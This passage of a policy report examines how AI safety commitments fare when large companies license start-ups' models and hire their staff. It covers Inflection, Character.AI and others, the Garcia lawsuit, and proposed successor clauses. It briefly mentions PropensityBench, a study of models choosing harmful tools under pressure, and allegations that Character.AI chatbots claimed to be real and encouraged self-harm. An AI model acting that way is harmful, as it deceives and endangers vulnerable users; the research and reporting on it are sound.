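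Shortly before speaking to FedScoop in November 2024, Scale had released Defense Llama, a model for military users that it built by further training Meta's Llama 3. It is debatable whether a fine-tuned Llama counts as a model "produced by the company". If it does, and if Defense Llama was Scale's most powerful model so far, the promises to red-team it and report on its safety applied in full.

Scale's record before its deal was poor. Wang and colleagues gave it 36.7%, the same score as Inflection. They also thought that some of the commitments, such as protecting model weights, did not suit companies that mostly don't develop models. This partly explains Scale's low score.

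Scale's last known comment on the commitments came seven months before the Meta deal, when it told FedScoop that it intended to follow through on them. There is no public sign that Scale has withdrawn the promises, renewed them under Droege or reported on them item by item.

Scale has continued to do work of the kind the commitments describe. In November 2025, for example, its researchers and academic colleagues published PropensityBench, which tests whether models under pressure choose harmful tools over safe ones. PropensityBench contributes to the safety research that the seventh commitment calls for, and it shows that Scale still had people capable of such work. It is not evidence that Scale tested its own models before releasing them, since testing other developers' models is part of its business.

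Meta made the White House commitments two months before Scale did, and it already had a safety framework when Alexandr Wang arrived. METR quotes Meta's promise to stop developing a model that reaches its critical risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the later version of Meta's rules. Scale remains a separate company, and Meta owns less than half of its shares, so a framework for Meta's models would not normally cover Scale's.

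### Covariant, Groq and a deal from 2026

Covariant built AI models that help robots handle objects in warehouses. In August 2024 Amazon hired Covariant's three leading co-founders, including Pieter Abbeel, and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive license to its models. *Amazon Boosted by Covariant* noted that the companies did not disclose the price. Covariant stayed in business to serve its existing customers. Covariant had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. When Amazon announced the agreement, it wrote about making its systems "safer" in the context of warehouse robots.

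The deal has mattered more for frontier AI than it seemed it would at the time. Abbeel now leads Amazon's research on frontier models, according to GeekWire. Amazon's safety framework covers that work.

In December 2025, Nvidia made a much larger deal, reportedly worth $20 billion, with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia received a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip technology and hired Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra, and other employees. Groq continued to operate under its finance chief, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service.

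Groq had made neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and most of the promises in them would have been a poor fit because it mainly ran other developers' models. Nvidia signed the White House commitments in September 2023, scored 50% in the assessment by Wang and colleagues, and has published a framework. But that framework covers the risks of AI models, so it barely applies to what Nvidia does with a license for chips.

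License-and-hire deals continued in 2026. In January, Google DeepMind hired Alan Cowen, chief executive of the voice AI company Hume AI, and several Hume engineers as part of a licensing agreement. The companies kept the terms private. Hume, which builds systems that respond to emotion in a speaker's voice, continued operating under a new chief executive.

Hume had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments, but it asked its customers to follow the published ethical guidelines of the Hume Initiative, an associated nonprofit that Cowen had led. The guidelines covered matters such as consent and the manipulation of people's emotions. Such guidelines apply to people who use the technology through Hume. They would bind a large company with its own license and copy of the technology only if the license included them.

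### The founders who later left

Several key people in these deals did not stay long with the hiring company. GeekWire found from LinkedIn profiles that four of the five Adept co-founders who joined Amazon had left by February 2026, when Luan announced his departure. Erich Elsen left after four months and now works at the data company Databricks. Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye left after about a year and joined Meta. Only Kelsey Szot remained. Prasad, the executive who had welcomed them, left Amazon at the end of 2025.

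Amazon then closed the AGI Lab, the San Francisco laboratory it had built around the Adept hires. The lab had about 80 people at its peak, but more than a dozen of the Adept group had left before it closed. *Agents, codebases, and teams* (Khandelwal, 2026) dates the closure to July 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* called it the clearest sign that Amazon was retreating from frontier AI. Amazon disputed this, saying large AI models were one of the most important things it was working on, and it continued to sell Nova Act.

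Amazon's 2025 framework named the "AGI SF Lab" as one of two examples of the company's investment in safety research, so closing the lab a year and a half later affected more than a product team. Amazon still had the framework after the closure. Something similar happened on a larger scale at Inflection, whose October 2023 policy described a safety team before the company lost most of its staff. Amazon is far better placed to repair the gap, since it has other researchers and has promised to revisit the framework at least once a year.

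In a similar case, Google licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026), the deal cost roughly $2.7 billion and brought co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026. Suleyman, by contrast, was still running Microsoft AI more than two years after leaving Inflection.

These departures weaken the argument that safety promises are secure because the people behind them now work under a bigger company's rules, since those rules cover people only while they work there. Odena and Nye moved from one company with a safety framework to another, but Elsen's new employer, Databricks, was not on METR's list. Promises are more stable when they apply to models rather than people. Amazon's framework, for example, still applied to its frontier models after Luan left.

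### Which deals resemble Inflection's?

Inflection's problem arises when a company makes safety promises and then loses the people it needs to keep them. This didn't happen at Adept, which lost most of its staff but had promised almost nothing, or at Scale, which had made the promises but kept most of its staff. If Meta had hired Scale's researchers as thoroughly as Microsoft hired Inflection's, Scale would have been a second case, and probably a more serious one, because Inflection's promises were looser in scope.

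On paper, the Adept, Covariant and Groq deals increased the number of people working under a published safety policy. The benefit depends on details that a company's signature on a safety commitment doesn't show, such as whether its policy covers the new staff's work and the licensed technology, and whether anyone tests the finished product as well as its base model.

Windsurf's two founders and about 40 other people went to a company with one of the more developed safety frameworks in the industry. Roughly 200 others, the customers and the models went to a company with no such framework, and those models have since become far more capable. Windsurf broke no safety promises because it had not made any. But a regulator that looked only at where the founders went would have missed the second move and concluded that the deal had improved safety oversight.

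| Deal | Date and reported price | Who moved | What was licensed | Remaining company | Start-up's promises | Hiring company's rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft | March 2024; about $650 million | Almost all staff | Models and other technology | Turned to business customers, later back to Pi | White House; own policy of October 2023; Seoul, after the deal | White House; framework followed in February 2025 |
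| Adept and Amazon | June 2024; total not public | Five co-founders and most staff | Agent technology, models, some datasets | Small team selling agents to businesses | A general statement on misuse | White House and Seoul; framework followed in February 2025 |
| Covariant and Amazon | August 2024; not disclosed | Three co-founders and about a quarter of staff | Robotics models | Continued to serve customers | Neither White House nor Seoul | White House and Seoul; framework followed in February 2025 |
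| Scale AI and Meta | June 2025; about $14.3 billion for 49% | Chief executive and a few staff | No central license | Kept most staff; cut 14% of jobs | White House | White House, Seoul and a framework |
| Windsurf and Google | July 2025; about $2.4 billion | Two founders and about 40 staff | Some of its technology | Sold to Cognition within days | Neither White House nor Seoul | White House, Seoul and a framework |
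| Groq and Nvidia | December 2025; about $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff | Chip technology | Kept its cloud service | Neither White House nor Seoul | White House, Seoul and a framework |
| Hume AI and Google | January 2026; not disclosed | Chief executive and several engineers | Voice technology | Continued under a new chief executive | Ethical guidelines for customers | White House, Seoul and a framework |

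## Has a court held a hiring company answerable for the start-up's product?

No court appears to have held a hiring company liable for harm from the product of a start-up whose staff it took on in a license-and-hire deal. The closest case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let almost all of her claims go ahead, including those against Google, which mostly concerned Google's own alleged conduct before it hired Character.AI's founders. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a finding on Google's liability.

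### Google's deal with Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed LaMDA, an early language model for open-ended conversation, as engineers at Google. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which takes this history from the mother's complaint, they tried to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or roles that users invent. In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with specialised cloud computing and received a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) in exchange.

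On 2 August 2024 Character.AI announced that Google would receive a non-exclusive license to its language model technology and that both founders would return to Google. Cai (2024), in *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*, noted that the deal resembled those Microsoft and Amazon had made in the preceding months. Unlike at Inflection, most of the staff stayed. According to The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI*, only some of the research team went with the founders, and the company's general counsel, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive. Character.AI kept running its chatbots.

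The deal was reportedly worth $2.7 billion, although investors had valued the company at little more than $1 billion the year before. Shibu (2024), in *Google Is Paying $2.7 Billion to Reportedly Rehire an Early Employee*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's main reason was to get Shazeer back. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reported that existing investors were to have their shares bought out. According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, Google gave up its convertible note and says it has no ownership stake. The license was non-exclusive, but the defendants told the court in April 2025 that Google was the only licensee.

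### The lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that Sewell had become dependent on the app and that its design was to blame. The app did not check users' ages, for example, and many of its characters insisted they were real people. Garcia amended her complaint in November, and in January 2025 Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss it, according to case documents cited in Garcia's testimony to a US Senate committee (Garcia, 2025).

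A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they could plausibly support a legal claim. Garcia therefore did not yet have to prove anything about Google, which could not yet bring evidence to contradict her.

Sewell died five months before Google announced the deal. The license and the hiring could not have contributed to his death, so Garcia had to base Google's liability on its earlier dealings with the founders and their company.

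### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia's first theory was that Google was like a manufacturer that supplies a part for someone else's product. Under Florida law, such a manufacturer can be liable if the part is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially helped integrate the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

Google argued that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in Character.AI, or any substantial role Google had played in putting one there. The judge partly agreed, reasoning that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI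 technology to the app's design.

The judge relied on the cloud partnership when assessing Google's role in building the app. Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have existed as a product without Google's chips, and the judge found this involvement sufficient at that stage. This part of the reasoning looks vulnerable because many AI start-ups depend on a large company's chips, and supplying chips is very different from deciding how a chatbot talks to a teenager. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic because it meant that a supplier of digital infrastructure could be liable as a component maker, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

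### Aiding and abetting

To claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies, Garcia had to allege that the start-up had done something wrongful, that Google actually knew about it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. It isn't enough that a company should have known. Google denied that it knew or that it gave substantial assistance.

According to the complaint, Google employees had studied the dangers of the LaMDA model and warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to its text. The judge reasoned that if Character.AI was built on LaMDA, Google could plausibly have known that the start-up was distributing a defective product.

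*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out a weakness in this inference. The judge could not consider what Google had done about the problem after 2021, or how Character Technologies had changed the technology. Evidence that either company had dealt with the danger could have reversed the result at summary judgment, a later stage at which a judge looks at the evidence and can end a case without a trial. The reasoning also has the awkward effect of making Google's caution in studying the risks and declining to release LaMDA the main evidence against it.

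On the claim that Google had assisted Character Technologies, the judge distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 case in which the US Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists who had used its service like anybody else. According to Garcia, Google offered its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

### Unjust enrichment

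A plaintiff who claims unjust enrichment seeks to recover a benefit that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep. In Florida, the plaintiff must have conferred that benefit directly on the defendant. Google said it had received nothing directly from Sewell.

Garcia replied that Google had benefited from access to models that Character Technologies had trained on its users' data. The judge rejected this argument because the benefit was indirect. Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the data itself, including Sewell's. The judge held that this could count as a direct benefit, but noted that the evidence might show the allegation to be untrue.

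The rejected argument matters most for other license-and-hire deals because it relates most closely to what Google obtained through the license. Under this judge's reasoning, a hiring company that licenses a model does not become answerable to the people whose conversations helped train it.

### What else the judge decided

Google also objected that five of the eight claims against it treated all the defendants as one entity. The judge found the complaint "not a model of clarity" but clear enough to answer.

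The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. The judge was not prepared to hold that it was speech at that stage. She also allowed the product liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as the missing age checks, rather than ideas the characters expressed. The only claim she dismissed for failing to meet the legal standard was intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia voluntarily dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

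The August 2024 deal came up mainly in a dispute over whether a Florida court had power over the founders, who didn't live there. Garcia alleged that they had set up Character Technologies to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google through a deal that left "a shell of a company" behind. The judge gave Garcia time to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise their objection again after 90 days. The judge did not decide whether the "shell" description was accurate, and it is hard to reconcile with reports that most of the staff had stayed. Garcia was arguing that the founders and their company should be treated as one, and proving that would not by itself have made Google responsible for the company's debts.

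Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed with the ruling. It said it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

### The settlement and later events

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, both founders and Google, according to ABC 17 News. It also reported that the defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

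Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, still described the case as settled that October, and there is no sign of a later ruling on Google's liability. A defendant may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Other plaintiffs can still cite the May 2025 ruling, though it applied Florida law and does not bind other courts.

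Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to harm themselves in conversations from 2025. The founders were back at Google by then, so the allegations are largely about how the remaining company ran its product. Oberoi notes that Character.AI has since added safety measures.

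Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It was losing $8–9 million a month as of August, according to 404 Media figures cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), and a court filing listed potential litigation liabilities among the causes of the bankruptcy.

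By then a second large company, Disney, had taken most of its staff. Disney hired 66 of the 86 employees before the bankruptcy and then offered $20 million for a non-exclusive license, Stenlund (2026) reported in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Disney as the winning bidder for that license. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

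Character.AI has asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally protects the buyer from old claims against the seller, whose creditors must seek payment from the sale proceeds instead. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract for buyers of the app contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for the sale. Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards, and the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to it.

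The bankruptcy gives anyone with a claim against Character.AI a strong practical reason to sue a richer company as well. They would still need a legal ground based on something that company did.

### Why an injury claim differs from a claim on a promise

Garcia did not need to show that anyone had promised her son anything. Personal injury law imposes duties on people who create risks, even if they never agreed to those duties. The judge found that the defendants could owe such a duty because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable danger that they could control.

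Anyone suing to hold Microsoft to Inflection's White House commitments would have to show that the commitments legally bound Inflection and then passed to Microsoft. Garcia's case helps with neither point. She did not argue that Google had inherited Character.AI's obligations through successor liability, and the judge did not rely on the White House commitments that Google itself had made in July 2023.

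The two kinds of claim also arise at different times. Garcia sued for compensation after a death. A promise to red-team a model is meant to find dangers before anyone is hurt, and a person who has not been injured generally cannot use injury law to make a company run the tests.

A safety promise could still serve as evidence in an injury case. Inflection's October 2023 policy described work with mental health professionals on difficult conversations. A plaintiff could cite this to show that the company knew such conversations were risky, while Inflection could cite it to show that it had taken care.

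### What a similar suit against Microsoft would need

A plaintiff would have to show that a defect in Pi caused an injury, and then connect the defect to Microsoft's own conduct. Nobody appears to have reported a lawsuit alleging that a defect in Pi caused an injury.

| Ground for the claim | What the plaintiff would have to show about Microsoft | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a component | It supplied a defective part of Pi, or substantially helped to build a part into it | Inflection trained its main models itself; Microsoft's technical role before the deal is unclear |
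| Aiding and abetting | It actually knew of wrongful conduct by Inflection and gave substantial help | Microsoft hired the people who built Pi; no public evidence of a defect they knew about |
| Unjust enrichment | It received something directly from the user, such as personal data | Pi's user data stayed with Inflection |
| Microsoft's own product | It used an Inflection model in a product that hurt someone | Microsoft has a license; no public evidence that it ran a model in a product |

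The date of the injury would matter a great deal. Before March 2024, Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money, and money alone is a weaker connection than the tailored computing and shared technology that Garcia alleged. A plaintiff suing over an injury from that period would need evidence that Microsoft had also helped design Pi or supplied something made for it.

A claim based on the months after the deal looks more promising. If the Microsoft employees who supported Inflection under the transition services agreement worked on Pi while knowing of a dangerous defect, a plaintiff could argue that Microsoft helped keep a harmful product running. Garcia could not argue this about Google, because her son died before Google's deal. The plaintiff would still need to know what those employees did, which the published record does not include.

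The connection would be even weaker for an injury after the support ended. Suleyman and his colleagues may have known about weaknesses in Pi from their time at Inflection, and a court would have to decide whether that counted as Microsoft's knowledge. Even if it did, knowledge without assistance would not be enough for aiding and abetting. Inflection has also changed Pi's models since then, so a plaintiff would have to trace the harm to something Microsoft's employees had contributed.

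## What wording would make a safety promise survive such a deal?

The clause lawyers normally use to make a promise outlast a sale would not have bound Microsoft in March 2024, because Microsoft did not buy Inflection. A duty to announce the loss of staff would have required Inflection to say publicly what had happened to its promises. A clause covering the team's new work at Microsoft would have had to depend on how many people one company hires from another. US labour law has had such a rule since 1972, but the White House accord of September 2026, as reported, has no similar clause.

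A clause binds only the companies that accept it. Microsoft had signed the same White House text as Inflection, so a duty on hiring companies in that text would have covered Microsoft. It would also have covered Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but not Cognition, which bought what was left of Windsurf. The table shows what would have been owed the day after the announcement under each of five possible clauses. "Owed" here means promised voluntarily, with no penalty unless a law or contract adds one.

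| Clause | Inflection's duty on 20 March 2024 | Microsoft's duty on 20 March 2024 | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successors and assigns | The same promises as the day before | None | Hire the staff and license the technology |
| Notice when most technical staff leave | Tell the government and the public | None | Spread the departures over a longer period |
| Licensees must accept the promises | Put them in Microsoft's license | Keep them for the licensed models | Replace the license with a promise not to sue |
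| Trigger based on the share of staff hired | Nothing new | Answer for each of Inflection's promises | Stop hiring just below the threshold |
| Public register with open withdrawal | Nothing, unless it wanted to leave | None | Stay on the register and do nothing |

### Successors and assigns

Under a typical clause, an agreement binds the parties "and their successors and assigns". A successor is usually a company that takes over another by merger, and an assign is someone who receives a party's rights or duties by transfer. Microsoft was neither, because Inflection kept its legal identity and its models and only licensed the models to Microsoft.

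Some contracts extend the clause to a buyer of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. That wording would not have helped in the Inflection deal either, but it would have worked for Cognition's purchase of Windsurf's business if Windsurf had made any promises and Cognition had accepted them as a condition of the sale. Drafters could also define "successor" to include a company that hires most of the staff, but that would in effect be a hiring trigger, and they would have to settle the same questions about whom to count.

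### Notice when the staff leave

If the White House text had required a signatory to give notice within ten days of losing more than half its technical staff within a year, Inflection would have had to do so, since it had lost almost everyone. A useful notice would have given the number who left, the person now responsible for each promise and any promise the company could no longer keep. Neither Inflection nor Microsoft published the number of departures in March 2024.

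US securities law already has a similar rule. A listed company must generally report a top executive's departure within four business days. Inflection was private, so the rule did not apply to it.

The clause should define carefully who counts as staff. The CMA records that Microsoft made one of its job offers to someone who had an outstanding offer from Inflection but did not yet work there. At a company of 70, a few such cases could decide whether a deal crosses a threshold. A majority test would also miss Google's deal with Windsurf, because the chief executive and researchers who left made up only about 16% of the staff. The clause should also apply when the chief executive, chief scientist or head of safety leaves.

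With notice, the government would have known in March 2024 whom to ask, instead of piecing it together from press reports, but the notice itself would not have gotten any model tested.

### Conditions in the license

Developers already attach conditions to models they give away. Meta's Llama license requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, and the Responsible AI Licenses, a family of model licenses, require anyone who redistributes a model to pass on its restrictions. Inflection could similarly have written its safety promises into Microsoft's license.

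Microsoft would have had few obligations as a result. The White House's model-specific promises did not cover Inflection-2.5, so the license would mainly have passed on the October 2023 policy, including the rule that a failed safety review bars a launch. Even that would have mattered only if Microsoft launched a licensed model. The condition would have covered only the licensed technology, although the staff who could build the next model had also moved to Microsoft. It would not have applied to MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft trained from scratch.

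Inflection would also have been unlikely to enforce the condition, since it depended on Microsoft for credit and engineering support. The license could have named the government as a party entitled to enforce it.

The clause is easy to avoid if the hiring company mainly wants protection from lawsuits, as Microsoft told the CMA it did. The AI developer could promise not to sue without granting a license, so the clause would have to cover any permission to use the technology. It should exclude ordinary customers, because a business that sends questions to Inflection 3.0 over the internet never receives the model weights and so cannot protect them.

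### What labour law does when the staff move

In *NLRB v. Burns*, the security company Burns replaced a competitor, Wackenhut, as the guard contractor at a Lockheed site in California. It hired 27 of Wackenhut's guards and brought in 15 of its own. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that Burns had to bargain with the Wackenhut guards' union but did not have to honour Wackenhut's contract with it. The court reasoned that imposing the old contract might "discourage and inhibit the transfer of capital", because a buyer may want a failing business only if it can change how the business works.

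The court extended the rule in *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987). A new company had bought the plant and machines of a failed textile firm and reopened after a gap of several months. By mid-January 1983, 36 of its 55 workers came from the old firm, but after it added a second shift, they made up slightly under half of the workforce. The court accepted the January count because the company by then had a "substantial and representative complement" of workers. It also asked whether the business was essentially the same, and found that the workers were doing the same jobs on the same machines.

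Both courts measured what share of the new employer's workforce came from the old employer, not what share of the old workforce had moved. When a large company hires a small team, these two measures give very different results.

A safety clause could borrow the rule's compromise, which requires a company that takes over a working group to deal with whoever the old promises were made to, but leaves it free to reach a different result. The rule does not concern safety, and nothing suggests that Inflection had a union.

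Under such wording, Microsoft would have had to meet the officials responsible for the White House commitments and publish an answer on each of Inflection's promises. It could have adopted the promise, pointed to an equivalent of its own, or declined and explained why. The eight White House commitments would have been easy to answer, since Microsoft had made them too. The October 2023 policy would have been harder, because Microsoft would have had to say whether any safety team could block Suleyman's division from launching a model and whether every release would come with safety documentation. Microsoft's later framework does not give any safety team that power to block a launch. Microsoft would not have had to answer for Pi's bug bounty, because Pi stayed with Inflection.

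The Supreme Court also said in *Burns* that an employer might have to consult the union before setting its first terms if it was "perfectly clear" that the employer planned to keep all the employees. Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees. A safety clause modelled on that exception would have required the talks before the team started work.

### Would Inflection's former staff have been a majority?

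The answer depends almost entirely on which part of Microsoft counts. Microsoft had more than 200,000 employees, so Inflection's 70 would have made up less than 0.04% of the company. They were almost certainly a minority of Microsoft AI too, because Nadella put the existing Copilot, Bing and Edge teams under Suleyman when he created the division.

People from Inflection could have formed a majority only in a narrower unit, such as a new group building models under Simonyan. If they made up most of that group on 20 March 2024, it would have passed the test. Microsoft has not published the group's membership, though. It also moved an existing generative AI team into the division, so it could have argued that the newcomers had joined a larger operation. US labour law recognises a similar argument, under which a small group absorbed into a bigger unit can lose its separate status.

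The other half of the test would have been easier to meet. The CMA found that the deal let the former Inflection team continue at Microsoft with its earlier plans for consumer AI products.

A safety clause would therefore work better if it counted the share of the start-up's staff that one company hires. This measure is also closer to the problem, because losing staff makes the start-up's promises hard to keep. A threshold of half would have given these results.

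| Deal | Share of the start-up's staff hired | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft | Almost all | Yes |
| Adept and Amazon | Most, though some leavers may have gone elsewhere | Probably |
| Character.AI and Google, 2024 | Both founders and some of the research team | No |
| Character.AI and Disney, 2026 | 66 of the 86 who then worked there, or 77% | Yes |
| Covariant and Amazon | About a quarter | No |
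| Windsurf and Google | About 16% | No |
| Scale AI and Meta | The chief executive and a few others | No |

Lowering the threshold to 15% for everyone would cover Google's deal with Windsurf, but also a lot of ordinary recruitment. It makes more sense to count only the people who build or test models, and to use a lower threshold when the hiring company also obtains rights to the technology. Employers often recruit from each other, but they seldom license technology from the company they are hiring from. The clause would also have to count hires by subsidiaries and add up hires over a period, or a company could take 40% of the staff in one month and the rest in the next.

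### A register of signatories

The US government had no procedure for recording what happened to a signatory. In July 2024 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) still cited commitments from all 15 companies that had signed the year before, and added Apple as the sixteenth. Inflection had lost its team four months earlier. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor whether companies kept their commitments.

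A register that companies had to withdraw from openly would not have changed much on 20 March. Inflection could have stayed on it without doing anything, as it did on the lists of signatories.

Requiring companies to renew their promises each year would fix this. Inflection signed on 21 July 2023, so its first renewal would have been due on 21 July 2024. That same month, it did not reply to *MIT Technology Review*'s questions about its progress. If it had missed the renewal too, the register would have listed its promise as lapsed. The drawback is that companies could easily get out of a promise by letting it lapse. But a lapse is better than a promise that nobody is working on, because customers and officials can see it.

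### The 2026 White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signed text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of control that each company promised: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee.

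The wording reported by the news agency ANI has no clause on successors, changes of ownership, licenses or departing staff. The closest provision is the promise to "empower an internal team", quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company whose whole team left would be breaking that promise until it built a new team, but the reported text does not require it to tell the public.

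The deadlines announced in December do not address the problem either. Stan (2026) lists five in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. None of these deadlines covers a team that forms on time and leaves the following spring, or requires the auditors to finish their work.

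Still, the accord's use of an outside auditor and independent directors is one feature that would have helped at Inflection. A hiring company does not normally recruit such people along with the engineers, so they would still be there to notice that the safety team had gone. Under the accord, they report within the company. Hoffman could hardly have served on such a committee in March 2024, because he was also a Microsoft director.

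*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nadella attended the White House lunch where the other chief executives agreed the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. They were the hiring companies in the Inflection, Adept and Covariant deals, so a staff clause in the accord would not bind them today. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that a British foundation drafted.

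Changes of ownership already matter to the accord's membership. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes Elon Musk as signing as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, and the December commitments name SpaceX. This caused no problem because Musk leads both businesses and wanted to take part. A buyer that did not want the promises would be a more serious test. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, so they could add a clause covering such a buyer before one appears.

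### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's approach relies less on who signed. Microsoft has signed the EU's voluntary code, whose safety chapter is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must clearly assign responsibility for managing risks and update their safety report on a model as the risks change. Both requirements continue to apply whether staff leave through a deal like Inflection's or one at a time, so a signatory that lost the people responsible for managing risks would have to assign others.

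The European Commission also keeps a public list of the code's signatories, which it updates as it confirms signatures. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may withdraw at any time, and the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated version. An update would work a little like a renewal, since outsiders could see who had signed again.

Withdrawal does not end a company's duties under the AI Act. Those duties fall on whoever provides a model in the EU, so they would apply to a powerful new Microsoft model wherever its developers used to work. The Act is more reliable than any successor clause for the duties it contains, but it would not carry over a promise that goes further, such as a safety team's power to bar a launch. It also came too late for Inflection, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

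### Objections to these clauses

Companies might refuse to sign. Start-up founders and investors want to be able to sell, and a clause that passes every promise to the hiring company could lower the price or end the talks. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of an accord that has no penalties, although their reasons are not known. The concern is serious for a clause that transfers promises in full, and much the same concern led the Supreme Court not to impose the old contract in *Burns*. It is weaker for a duty to publish a notice or an answer, because a few pages on safety would not have changed Microsoft's decision to spend what was reportedly about $650 million on the Inflection deal.

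A hiring trigger could also hurt the employees. California, where Inflection is based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, and US antitrust law can make it a crime for employers to agree not to hire each other's staff. A clause that banned or taxed such hires would be bad policy and possibly illegal. A duty to answer questions after the hiring would leave every employee free to accept the job. A company just below the threshold might still turn away the last few applicants, but a lighter duty would give it less reason to do so.

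The strongest objection in Inflection's case is that the remaining company may be small and no longer build frontier models, so regular reports on weapons risks would be a poor use of its few employees' time. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's place in the AI supply chain. This suggests that the company should be allowed to withdraw from promises about frontier models if it publicly explains why, but should keep those that fit the products it still runs. For Inflection, these would include safety documentation for Inflection 3.0 and research on how Pi affects its users. The Seoul commitments already called for public explanations of such changes, but Inflection apparently never gave one, so the duty to explain needs a deadline and a visible consequence for missing it.

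A short clause could meet most of these objections:

> If more than half of the people who build or test a signatory's models leave within a year, the signatory will announce it within ten days. If a signatory hires more than half of another signatory's model builders and testers within a year, or hires a quarter of them and gains any right to use that company's models, the hiring company will state publicly within 90 days whether it adopts, replaces or declines each of the other company's safety promises, and why. A signature lapses unless the company renews it each year.

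Under this wording, Inflection would have had to give notice by 29 March 2024, counting from the announcement, and Microsoft would have had to answer by 17 June. Microsoft could still have declined everything in the October 2023 policy, but only in public. The clause would not bind a hiring company that had never signed, and the hiring company would have nothing to answer if the start-up had made no safety promises.
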